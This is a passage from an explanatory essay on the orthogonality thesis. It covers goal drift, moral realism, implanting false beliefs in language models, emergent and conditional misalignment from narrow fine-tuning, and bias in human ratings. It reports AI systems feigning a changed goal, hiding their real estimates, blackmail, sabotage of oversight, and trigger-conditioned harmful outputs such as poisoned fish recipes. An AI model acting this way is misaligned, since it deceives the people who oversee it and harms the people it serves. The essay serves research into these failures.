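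Other changes to a final goal would be less welcome. When two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one can gain by making itself unable to bear getting less than $80, but if both do this, they get nothing. A machine that expects enemies could teach itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and each one would advance its original goal of increasing the number of paperclips.

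A series of sensible bargains can also leave an agent working against its original goal. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to value both products equally, so that they can trust each other. Then they meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks will more than make up for the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, though it judged each change an improvement at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first change should have included a condition ruling out any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal.

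They present these cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. (Arbital uses "strong" for a different claim, about how hard a goal is to pursue.) The cases don't refute a weaker form, according to which each such combination is possible in some environment. Where many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, they might all end up with nearly the same goal, the one best suited to influencing other machines. But a machine that is much more powerful than anyone else doesn't need to bargain and can keep whatever goal it has.

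None of these machines changes its goal because the new one is better. A kidnapper whose goal was to make paperclips could have made an ecosystem preserver give up its goal in the same way. People could benefit from such a bargain only while the machine still needed something from them and they could check what its goal was. Miller and colleagues point out that the machine would serve its old goal even better if it could convince people that it had changed goals when it hadn't.

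### Could any argument move every mind?

Imagine that a paperclip maximiser is about to take you apart but lets you try to change its mind. Miller and colleagues suggest that if it had made a mathematical error, you could save yourself by pointing it out. Otherwise, the only thing they can think of that you could say that would matter to it is a reason why sparing you would lead to more paperclips.

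Even a perfect argument persuades only a listener who is disposed to follow it, as Lewis Carroll showed in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this as another premise and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a further premise connecting all three to the conclusion, and he is still adding premises when the story ends.

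Yudkowsky made a related claim in his essay "No Universally Compelling Arguments" (2008), that for any argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind isn't convinced. He reasoned that a mind is a physical system, and if one system accepts an argument, another could reject it. A trillion bits are enough to specify 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

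This is probably true, but it includes minds that reject arithmetic or never draw a conclusion from anything, and such a mind couldn't run a hospital. If we consider only superintelligences, most of the minds like the Tortoise are excluded. The question is then whether being unmoved by a moral argument would make a machine worse at anything else. A paperclip maximiser that refused to draw logical conclusions would soon lose track of its own factories, but knowing that people would suffer and not caring wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it made.

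Moral realists can accept all this, because an argument can be sound even if some minds ignore it, just as the sides of the triangle are equal whatever the Tortoise thinks. They would say that the paperclip maximiser is wrong about what matters. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't refute this, since it shows only that a correct argument can fail to change a machine's mind.

### Why goals might improve with intelligence

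Many people expect more intelligent minds to have better goals, because more intelligent people seem to. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. There were exceptions, such as the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who were enthusiastic Nazis. But the scientists who opposed Nazism had human feelings and had grown up among other people, so we can infer little from this pattern about minds that have neither human feelings nor a human upbringing.

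Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might find cooperation useful, it might keep a kind disposition it already had, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately arranged it.

Petersen is more hopeful. He begins with a problem that the usual paperclip story leaves out. Do staples count as paperclips? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long, snaps when used, or exists only in a computer simulation? Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity has to learn what its goal is. But if it corrects its final goal to meet some standard, that standard was apparently its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it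 hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

His solution is that the machine can fill in a vague goal by making it cohere with its beliefs and other aims. For example, it would give up trying to make paperclips from a material that doesn't exist. He thinks coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal itself.

Petersen then argues that a coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves, which Hortense fails to do. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. The machine passes its goal on to its successors, and it would see that its designers passed their goals on to it in much the same way. It would work out that they wanted paperclips to hold paper together, so making them would be pointless once all the paper and all the people were gone. The designers also got their goals partly from other people,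 so the machine would end up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks this search is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

He argues from six claims, five that he thinks Bostrom already accepts and one of his own. He puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, because each claim may be plausible while all six together are much less so. If the claims were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%.

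The weakest claim is probably the one Petersen adds, that a machine looking for coherence would respect what its makers intended. A man may know exactly why his parents sent him to law school and still become a drummer without his plans being incoherent. Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't cover a simple goal that programmers could specify exactly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described piece of wire.

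Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational agent would be fully moral, and Christine Korsgaard has defended a modern version of this view. If they are right, and if greater intelligence makes a mind more rational in their sense, a superintelligence should be morally better than we are. Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard that someone like the Roman emperor Caligula could want to maximize suffering and still be thoroughly coherent. Kantians can say that this Caligula is not fully rational, but then their kind of rationality seems to include morality from the start. A machine might be superb at prediction and planning without being rational in that sense. A machine that was rational in that sense might still alarm its makers, because it could reject as irrational the goals they gave it.

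Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Animals learned about the world because knowledge helped them to survive, and their values tell them what to pay attention to. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Without values to filter out irrelevant details, a mind would have too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to think about hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and much else.

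Heylighen thinks language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing which steps are plausible, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. He expects that a model designing an efficient paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that a machine with one rigid goal could never be intelligent enough to carry out the paperclip scenario.

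He is right that no mind can consider everything. But chess programs became better than any human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, and their only aim is to win. They estimate which positions tend to lead to a win and ignore most of the rest. A paperclip maximiser could similarly estimate which options tend to lead to more paperclips. Even if intelligence depends on values, they don't have to be ours. A wolf's values help it notice which deer is limping without making it care about the deer's welfare.

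Heylighen's point about human writing is stronger, because a system that learns from people what to consider may well start with many of their concerns. But he also warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends training models not to do such things. This training wouldn't be necessary if absorbing human values were enough to rule out immoral plans.

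### Three things that would have to be true

Moral realists have a more direct reason for optimism. If some goals are objectively better than others, a superintelligence might discover which they are and adopt them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a system able to reason about ethics would reconsider a goal like paperclips. Häggström replies that this works only if three premises are all true, and he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

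1. Some moral claims are objectively true.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent system can find out what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent system that finds out will act accordingly.

If no moral claim is objectively true, there is no moral truth for a machine to discover, and its failure to conclude that killing is wrong is not a defect. Häggström points out that intelligence also involves not believing falsehoods, and that a more intelligent machine is less likely to think the moon is made of green cheese.

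Even if moral truths exist, intelligence might not be enough to find them. Bostrom suggests that understanding them fully might require some other faculty, which a system could lack while being excellent at prediction and planning. Physicists can test a theory against measurements, but it isn't clear what a system could measure to find out whether patients ought to be asked for consent.

The premise about action is stronger than motivational internalism. Internalism allows the motivation to act on a moral judgement to be very weak and, as Dung points out, doesn't apply to a system that makes no sincere moral judgements.

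The premises are also in some tension with each other. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. From these figures alone, the share who favour both could be from about 7% to 41%. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 27%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

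Even if all three premises are true, people might not survive. Häggström recalls that in 2014 Bostrom considered the possibility that the moral truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. A system that acted on it would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested as a compromise that we might keep the Milky Way and let the system have the other hundred billion galaxies. But if the premise about action is true, the system might not agree to leave us even one galaxy.

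Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis in 2013 by describing what follows from denying it. If no superintelligence could have a certain goal, then a society determined to build one with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and no training method or course of evolution could produce one either. This is hard to believe about the goal of making paperclips, because a large company could employ thousands of brilliant people to make as many as possible, and they would be very good at it. An opponent might answer that these people want their salaries, and that nobody could want paperclips for their own sake after enough reflection. But a machine that pursued paperclips as efficiently as the company, and never stopped, would be just as dangerous whether or not it wanted them for their own sake.

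Dung finds some support for Armstrong's side in reinforcement learning. It works for a very wide range of rewards, including pointless ones, as long as the system receives them often enough to learn. For example, systems trained on video games have learned to circle indefinitely to collect points. Dung leaves open whether abilities as broad as a superintelligence's could also come from training on almost any reward. If such abilities required particular rewards, intelligence would put some limits on goals. He also isn't sure that the argument extends to systems trained in other ways.

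The case for worrying about superintelligence doesn't need every goal to be possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on the weaker claim that making a system very capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. Someone who agreed with Petersen's 30% could accept that claim and still think a bad outcome more likely than not.

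The truth might also lie between the two sides. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of a system's goal as a point that moves as the system reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if Häggström's three premises are true. There might instead be several resting places, some good for people and some terrible, and where a system ended up would depend on where it started. Before the hospital's engineers left a system to think for a year, they would then need to know where it is likely to end up if it starts with the death rate as its goal.

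## Can a mind reason well in general and badly about one subject?

The hospital system that misreads its letters has an ordinary goal. It interprets drug trials as well as any statistician, but makes mistakes in working out what patients want.

One argument against the orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence wouldn't reason badly about ethics alone. Nobody expects a machine to reason brilliantly about everything except black holes, so there is no reason to expect one that does so about everything except ethics. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. It can't learn such truths by observation, so if it can discover them, it should be able to discover moral truths too.

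The comparison with black holes is a good argument against a gap that appears by accident. But companies deliberately train their systems on what to say about right and wrong, and nobody punishes a system for its conclusions about black holes. The comparison with mathematics has a different weakness. A false belief about what is worth valuing may be consistent with everything else a machine believes, so it may never lead to a contradiction, as a false belief in mathematics eventually does.

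### Forty operations

There is also a practical argument against a lasting gap, since a small amount of evidence can overcome a very strong prejudice. Suppose the hospital system is almost certain that only 2% of patients mind when surgeons remove something extra without asking, and gives the rival theory that 30% mind a one-in-a-million chance. It then operates on 40 patients without asking, and 12 of them complain. If everyone who minds complains, this result is about ten billion times as likely under the rival theory, so the system should now think the rival theory about 10,000 times as probable as its own.

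A system that reasons badly can avoid this by adding another belief, for example that surgery makes 30% of patients irritable. Both theories then predict 12 complaints, so the system learns nothing from the letters. But if irritability causes the complaints, sedatives should reduce them, and patients whose surgeon happened to ask them first should complain as often as the others, since they had the same operations. When these predictions fail, the system has to add another belief to explain the failure, and another when patients sue the hospital months after recovering.

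The excuses also make its plans worse. It hires too few people to answer complaints, sets aside too little money for lawsuits, and books operating theatres for patients who have already gone elsewhere. A good planner would notice that its plans kept failing in the same way.

Suppose the system does notice, drops its theory and learns to predict complaints almost perfectly. It may still hold that asking for consent isn't worth a single extra death. Further complaints can't count against this view, because the system already expects them. If lawsuits became expensive enough, it might ask patients for consent in order to save money for ventilators, but it would stop again if a new law capped the damages. Experience has corrected its beliefs about what patients value without changing its view of what is worth valuing. The patients are no better off, because the system now understands their complaints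 but is either indifferent to them or disagrees with them.

### Clever people with blind spots

People who reason well in general can still reason badly about a particular subject. Some very able people reject evolution, for instance. Psychologists have studied a more common fault called myside bias, which is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side.

In one experiment by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, American students read that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. When the car was German, about 78% thought the United States should ban it. When it was a Ford, about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak concluded in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) that the size of this bias towards one's own side has very little relation to intelligence.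 *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the British Psychological Society, describes similar findings for several other biases, including the effect of wording on people's choices. Most of this evidence comes from university students, who differ less in intelligence than people in general do, so the studies may have missed a modest relation.

Some evidence suggests that ability can even make the problem worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. Some of them saw these figures from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

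| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with about 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. Someone who notices only that 223 is the largest number may conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes counted against it.

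People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, answers divided along political lines. Among those who were best with numbers, people whose politics matched the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics didn't. Among the less numerate, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people use their skill selectively, accepting the tempting answer if they like it and doing the division that reveals the mistake if they don't.

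An experiment with 504 Australian adults found the same effect with figures about climate change, but other attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, particularly on whether the most numerate people are the most biased. It is safer to conclude that numeracy doesn't remove the bias than that numeracy worsens it.

People have a motive for this kind of error. A man who changes his mind about gun laws may lose friends, and he loses almost nothing by being wrong, because his one vote won't change the law. The hospital system doesn't risk friendships by changing its conclusions, and its mistakes about patients have serious consequences. If it has a blind spot of its own, something in its design or training must produce and maintain that blind spot.

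### How a machine could get one

One possible cause of bad reasoning about a single subject is a component that learning never updates. Suppose a system learns only from patients' messages that a fixed program has sorted under medical headings. The program has no heading for objections, so it labels angry messages "agitation". This might not matter for long, because a good learner would discover that "agitation" predicts lawsuits and treat it accordingly. The error lasts only if the program discards information the system can't get anywhere else. If the program files messages about pain and messages about consent under the same heading and then deletes the text, the system can't tell them apart later, however well it reasons.

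Data can also go missing. Suppose the hospital operates on 1,000 patients without asking, and 300 of them mind. Of these, 240 move to another hospital and never fill in the satisfaction survey. Of the 760 patients who do, 60 are unhappy, so the system estimates that about 8% of patients mind, when the true figure is 30%. At first this is only ignorance. It becomes bad reasoning if the system has a record of the 240 departures and doesn't investigate them, although it would if 240 people had dropped out of a drug trial.

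Or training might penalise certain conclusions. The hospital's lawyers could have the system retrained so that it loses points whenever it writes that the hospital has wronged someone. This case is the closest to the man with the gun laws, because the system is now penalised for the conclusion whatever the evidence. But the penalty applies only to what the system writes. It might come to believe that the hospital never wrongs anyone, or it might learn not to report its real estimate. Both would earn the same score, so the lawyers couldn't tell from the score which had happened.

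### Leaving people out on purpose

Some researchers have suggested creating such a gap deliberately. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that safety researchers should put more effort into advanced AI that has no model of human beings. By this they mean anything that captures how people think, choose or approve, such as a program that predicts whether people will say yes to a plan.

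The paper's main example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Its makers aren't sure it is safe, so they first try it on invented cities and inspect the results. The designs look sensible and come with good arguments. How far the makers should trust them depends on what the system has learned about people. If it has learned nothing about them, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system couldn't have aimed at looking good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have aimed at approval instead of a good design.

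Suppose each system produces 100 designs, of which 60 are good, and the inspectors approve all the good ones. They also approve 4 of the 40 bad designs from the system that knows nothing about people, so about 94% of the designs they approve are good. The other system knows what inspectors like and makes its bad designs attractive, so the inspectors approve 36 of the 40. Only about 63% of its approved designs are good, although the inspectors worked just as hard. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests. The higher the student's mark, the less the teacher can learn from it about how well the student knows the subject.

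They also worry about programming mistakes. If someone accidentally swaps a plus sign for a minus sign in the goal of a machine that solves abstract puzzles, the machine will try to fail at puzzles. The same mistake in a machine whose goal describes what people want could make it pursue what they most want to avoid. A machine that understands human psychology well is also better able to deceive its makers about what it is doing.

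Keeping a machine from learning about people is hard, though, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. Designing a good transport system requires knowing how far people will walk and how long they will wait. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. Anyone who corrects the machine's reasoning also teaches it something about what supervisors notice. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a machine trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human writing and video, and language models are trained on human writing.

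A machine like this would be ignorant of people, but it wouldn't necessarily reason badly about any subject. If it became a superintelligence, it would probably stay ignorant only while it was isolated. It might learn more about people from the files in one hospital cabinet than its makers had spent years trying to hide.

### 222 + 222 = 555

A machine that is ignorant of a subject is easier to imagine than one that believes something false about the subject while knowing everything related to it. Yudkowsky has illustrated the difficulty by asking why it would be hard to build a generally intelligent machine that believed 222 + 222 = 555.

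Such a machine can also work out that 222 + 222 = 444, so it can conclude that 444 = 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number then shows that the number equals zero. A hospital system that followed this reasoning would conclude that a full blood bank and an empty one contain the same amount of blood.

To stop the machine from reaching 444, its makers would need to block every route, including doubling 222, adding 223 and 221, and counting two boxes of 222 bandages. The machine would more likely keep using correct arithmetic in its work and say "555" only when somebody asked for the sum.

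Yudkowsky used the comparison to explain why he expects it to be hard to train a very capable AI to let people correct it or switch it off. He thinks accepting correction would be an exception to the general reasoning that makes the AI capable. Training might produce the right behaviour on familiar problems, but he expects the exception to fail on problems unlike those in training.

A false belief about patients is easier to maintain than a false belief about arithmetic. The belief that patients don't mind losing their say doesn't imply a contradiction such as 0 = 1, but it does conflict with medical law, many novels, and much of what teenagers say to their parents, all of which show that people want to make their own decisions. The belief that asking patients isn't worth the trouble has fewer such conflicts, since a system can hold it and still be right about all three.

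### Baking cakes at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well false beliefs survive in language models. They tried to implant 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer had turned down a new league. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

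The researchers compared three methods: telling the model the claim in its instructions, editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the relevant fact, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model kept mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations.

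The researchers taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then asked it to write software for a smart oven and to answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries and how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. Models trained on the invented documents used most of the false claims in such tasks, as did models given the claims in their instructions. Editing the network to add the claims worked poorly.

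The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had another AI argue with it for four turns. Models that had only been given instructions often gave way, while models trained on the documents mostly kept their beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade the other AI. Asking a model to think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text), made almost no difference. One model noted in its reasoning that most recipes recommend 350°F but still chose 450°F.

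A later paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), sought a similar effect with less effort by training a model to treat everything stated in a marked part of its instructions as true. This worked better than instructions alone, but the beliefs were weaker than those from reading thousands of documents about one claim, and they didn't withstand repeated challenges.

The false law of gravity was less stable even with the documents. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the models internally treated implanted claims differently from real knowledge. A simple test usually classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter test, on a smaller model, still distinguished most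 of them from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones.

These results support part of Yudkowsky's comparison. A false belief survives best where little else contradicts it. A hospital could probably train a language model to believe that a recent survey found local patients happy to leave decisions to doctors. The belief that patients everywhere don't mind losing their say would be more like the false law of gravity. The model might use it while planning operations but reject it in a seminar on medical ethics. However, the model trained on the false law of gravity did use it in calculations, so the error affected more than what the model said. A system can apparently act on a belief in one setting and reject it in another.

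The experiments concern single facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test beliefs about what ought to be done. It's also unclear how their results extend to much more capable systems. They found some evidence that the method works better on larger models, and that it works even on models that know about it, so we can't assume that more capable systems would resist it. But none of these models could bake a cake and see how it turned out. A superintelligence that ran a bakery with false beliefs about baking would soon burn many cakes, which would give it evidence against those beliefs.

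### From insecure code to robbing banks

A fault that a developer trains into one small part of a model's behaviour can spread to other parts. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. When they then asked the model about other things, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that humans should be enslaved or destroyed. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

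Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on a longer list of 48. They also trained models on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user requested the code for a class on security. Those models behaved normally on the standard questions, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

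The effect doesn't require code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars, personal finance and several other subjects, and each kind made it misbehave broadly. The model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Rewarding a model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had similar results.

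Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside the model that the training had strengthened. They called the one that most affected its behaviour a "toxic persona", and strengthening it in an ordinary model made that model misbehave too. The model may have learned to play the kind of character who would give bad advice about cars. If so, these experiments don't show that it came to believe the advice, and we learn more from them about how bad behaviour spreads than about how reasoning fails.

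An experiment by Nadaf bears on whether a fault can stay within one subject. Nadaf found a group of internal patterns that distinguish reckless speakers from careful ones, and blocked it while training a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The block reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. This is one experiment on one model, and another method might prevent the spread without preventing the narrow behaviour.

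The spread isn't universal. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would go wrong. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and found that models with nearly the same overall score could go wrong in different ways. They warn that the scores also depend on which AI judges the answers and on the threshold researchers choose, and they consider it an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

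### Only when someone mentions fish

Some faults stay confined to prompts that share a theme with the harmful training data, even when the prompts are otherwise unrelated to it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when it was told "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip. When it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned.

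They found similar results with code. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they told it to write each answer as a string in Python code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. The questions were still about wishes, boredom and money, so only the format resembled the insecure code.

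Wang and colleagues reported that training a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues followed the insecure code with up to 10,000 harmless examples, and some misalignment remained. The standard questions produced almost no misaligned answers, but with the Python format the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. At that rate, a hospital system that made 100,000 decisions a week in that format would make about 410 bad ones.

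Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had asked for as teaching material. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but when they presented those questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. With the older GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%, so the size of the effect depends a great deal on the model.

These faults were limited to fish, file formats and phrases about teaching, because those features distinguished the bad examples from the rest. A hospital system might therefore have a gap that nobody would describe as a gap about human values. It could discuss consent sensibly with the ethicists but ignore it whenever a case arrived as a row in the operating schedule, if its training had rewarded ignoring it in that format. Describing one case in two styles, as in the earlier test of the hospital systems, could reveal this only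 if one of the styles was the schedule's.

A superintelligence could run such tests on itself and would probably find the inconsistency quickly. We can't infer from the experiments what it would do next, because the models in them had no chance to examine or retrain themselves. It would have a reason to fix the schedule if it wanted to treat patients as they wish, but if it wanted only a low death rate, it might decide instead that what it had been telling the ethicists was wrong.

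## Why might errors about values survive when other errors are corrected?

A system that discusses consent sensibly with ethicists but ignores it when scheduling operations can discover that it is inconsistent, but it can't as easily tell whether what it says or what it does is mistaken. If it had two inconsistent beliefs about how much weight a bridge can hold, it could eventually learn which was false by seeing how the bridge held up under traffic.

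If engineers believe that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes and it collapses under a 30-tonne lorry, the collapse shows that they were wrong, whatever anyone thinks. No comparable event shows that a surgeon was wrong to remove a growth without asking the patient. The patient may be angry, but his anger shows only that he thinks the surgeon should have asked. Someone still has to judge whether he is right, and if that person judges badly, only another judgement can expose the error.

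The contrast has exceptions. An engineer who says that a bridge will stand for 500 years won't live to find out, and lawsuits can correct a hospital system's predictions of what patients will do. But the system could still be wrong about what is worth valuing. It could also stay wrong about what patients would endorse on reflection, because people seldom do the reflecting.

### A thousand ratings

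Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, so the system's judgement is tested against the raters' judgement. Suppose a hospital hires people to rate 1,000 decisions. In 900 cases, they would give the same rating after a week's thought. In the other 100, a surgeon operated without asking but apologised charmingly afterwards, and the raters approved because they liked the apology. After a week's thought, they would condemn all 100.

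A system that predicts these ratings perfectly will match what the raters would endorse on reflection only 90% of the time. More intelligence can't raise the 90%, because training measures only how well the system predicts the ratings, and it already does that perfectly. A cruder system that considered only whether the patient had agreed might match the ratings 90% of the time and the raters' reflective judgments every time. Training would treat the 100 cases where it was right and the ratings were wrong as errors, and would adjust the system until apologies raised its ratings too.

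Errors about values can survive because they all go the same way. If a hospital had five people rate each decision, and each rater made random mistakes one time in ten, the majority would be wrong in only about 9 cases out of 1,000. But if a charming apology sways all five raters in 100 cases, the majority is wrong in all 100, and hiring 500 raters wouldn't help. The errors also become more common once the hospital acts on the ratings. If the raters would approve 400 decisions on reflection but now approve those 400 and the 100 with charming apologies, a hospital that does only what they approve is wrong one time in five.

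The hospital could ask its raters to spend a week reconsidering 30 cases chosen at random. These would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the mistakes, and a clever system might then infer what the mistakes had in common. But this would correct only the kinds of mistake that the raters recognized during that week. If they needed a year to see through a charming apology, they would still find nothing wrong with any of the 30 cases.

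### What does the smoker want?

Perhaps the hospital should ignore ratings and watch what people choose for themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from their behavior. It produces a reward function, which assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that behaviour alone can't determine those numbers. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. All the person's skill, bias and foolishness belong to the planner. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

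A man who smokes in every break at work fits at least three such pairs:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smokes |

We can't tell from a man's smoking whether he likes it, dislikes it or doesn't care. His doctor might suggest that he would rather not smoke, and plans sensibly about most things but not about nicotine, which would also fit his behavior.

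Watching a smoker for longer doesn't reveal whether he wants to smoke. If he stops when the price of cigarettes doubles, he may be rational and want the money more than he wants to smoke. He may instead be anti-rational, always doing what he hates most, and hate keeping the money even more than he hates smoking. Or he may be indifferent to rewards and follow a rule about prices. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, including what the man would do in situations that will never arise, so more observation would add nothing. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a procedure that turns rewards into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores rewards can produce the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

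The same ambiguity arises in cases more realistic than the anti-rational smoker. Suppose a patient refuses an operation. He may be acting sensibly because he wants the final say over his own body, or he may want only to be healthy but be too frightened to choose well. A hospital system that assumes he is frightened can predict his refusal as accurately as one that assumes he wants the final say. The earlier theory that surgery makes patients irritable failed when sedatives didn't reduce the complaints. But a theory about what patients really want, combined with a matching planner (a model of how they choose), can always avoid false predictions, even if it is wrong about what they want.

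Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a machine's regret if it guesses wrong, which is the difference between how well its policy does and how well the best policy would have done, as measured by the person's true reward function. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the machine does, there is some possible reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. If the worst possible regret is 100 points, the machine can't guarantee a regret below 50. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean the machine will usually do so badly.

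### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. Every sunrise so far fits the theory that the sun will stop rising next Tuesday, but that theory needs an extra clause about Tuesday. We might expect the same preference for simplicity to rule out the anti-rational smoker.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the shortest program for the smoker's whole policy is a million bits long, no pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy with only a little extra code.

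The indifferent pair is hardly any longer than the policy, since it only adds an instruction to follow the policy whatever the rewards are. For the rational pair, the program can give one point to the action the policy prescribes and none to any other, then pick the action with the most points. The anti-rational pair is the rational pair with a couple of minus signs added. All three therefore take about a million bits.

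The doctor's account must also specify which of the man's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. People who use this measure of simplicity usually halve a theory's starting probability for each extra bit. If the added information takes 10,000 bits, the doctor's account starts with a negligible probability compared with the other three.

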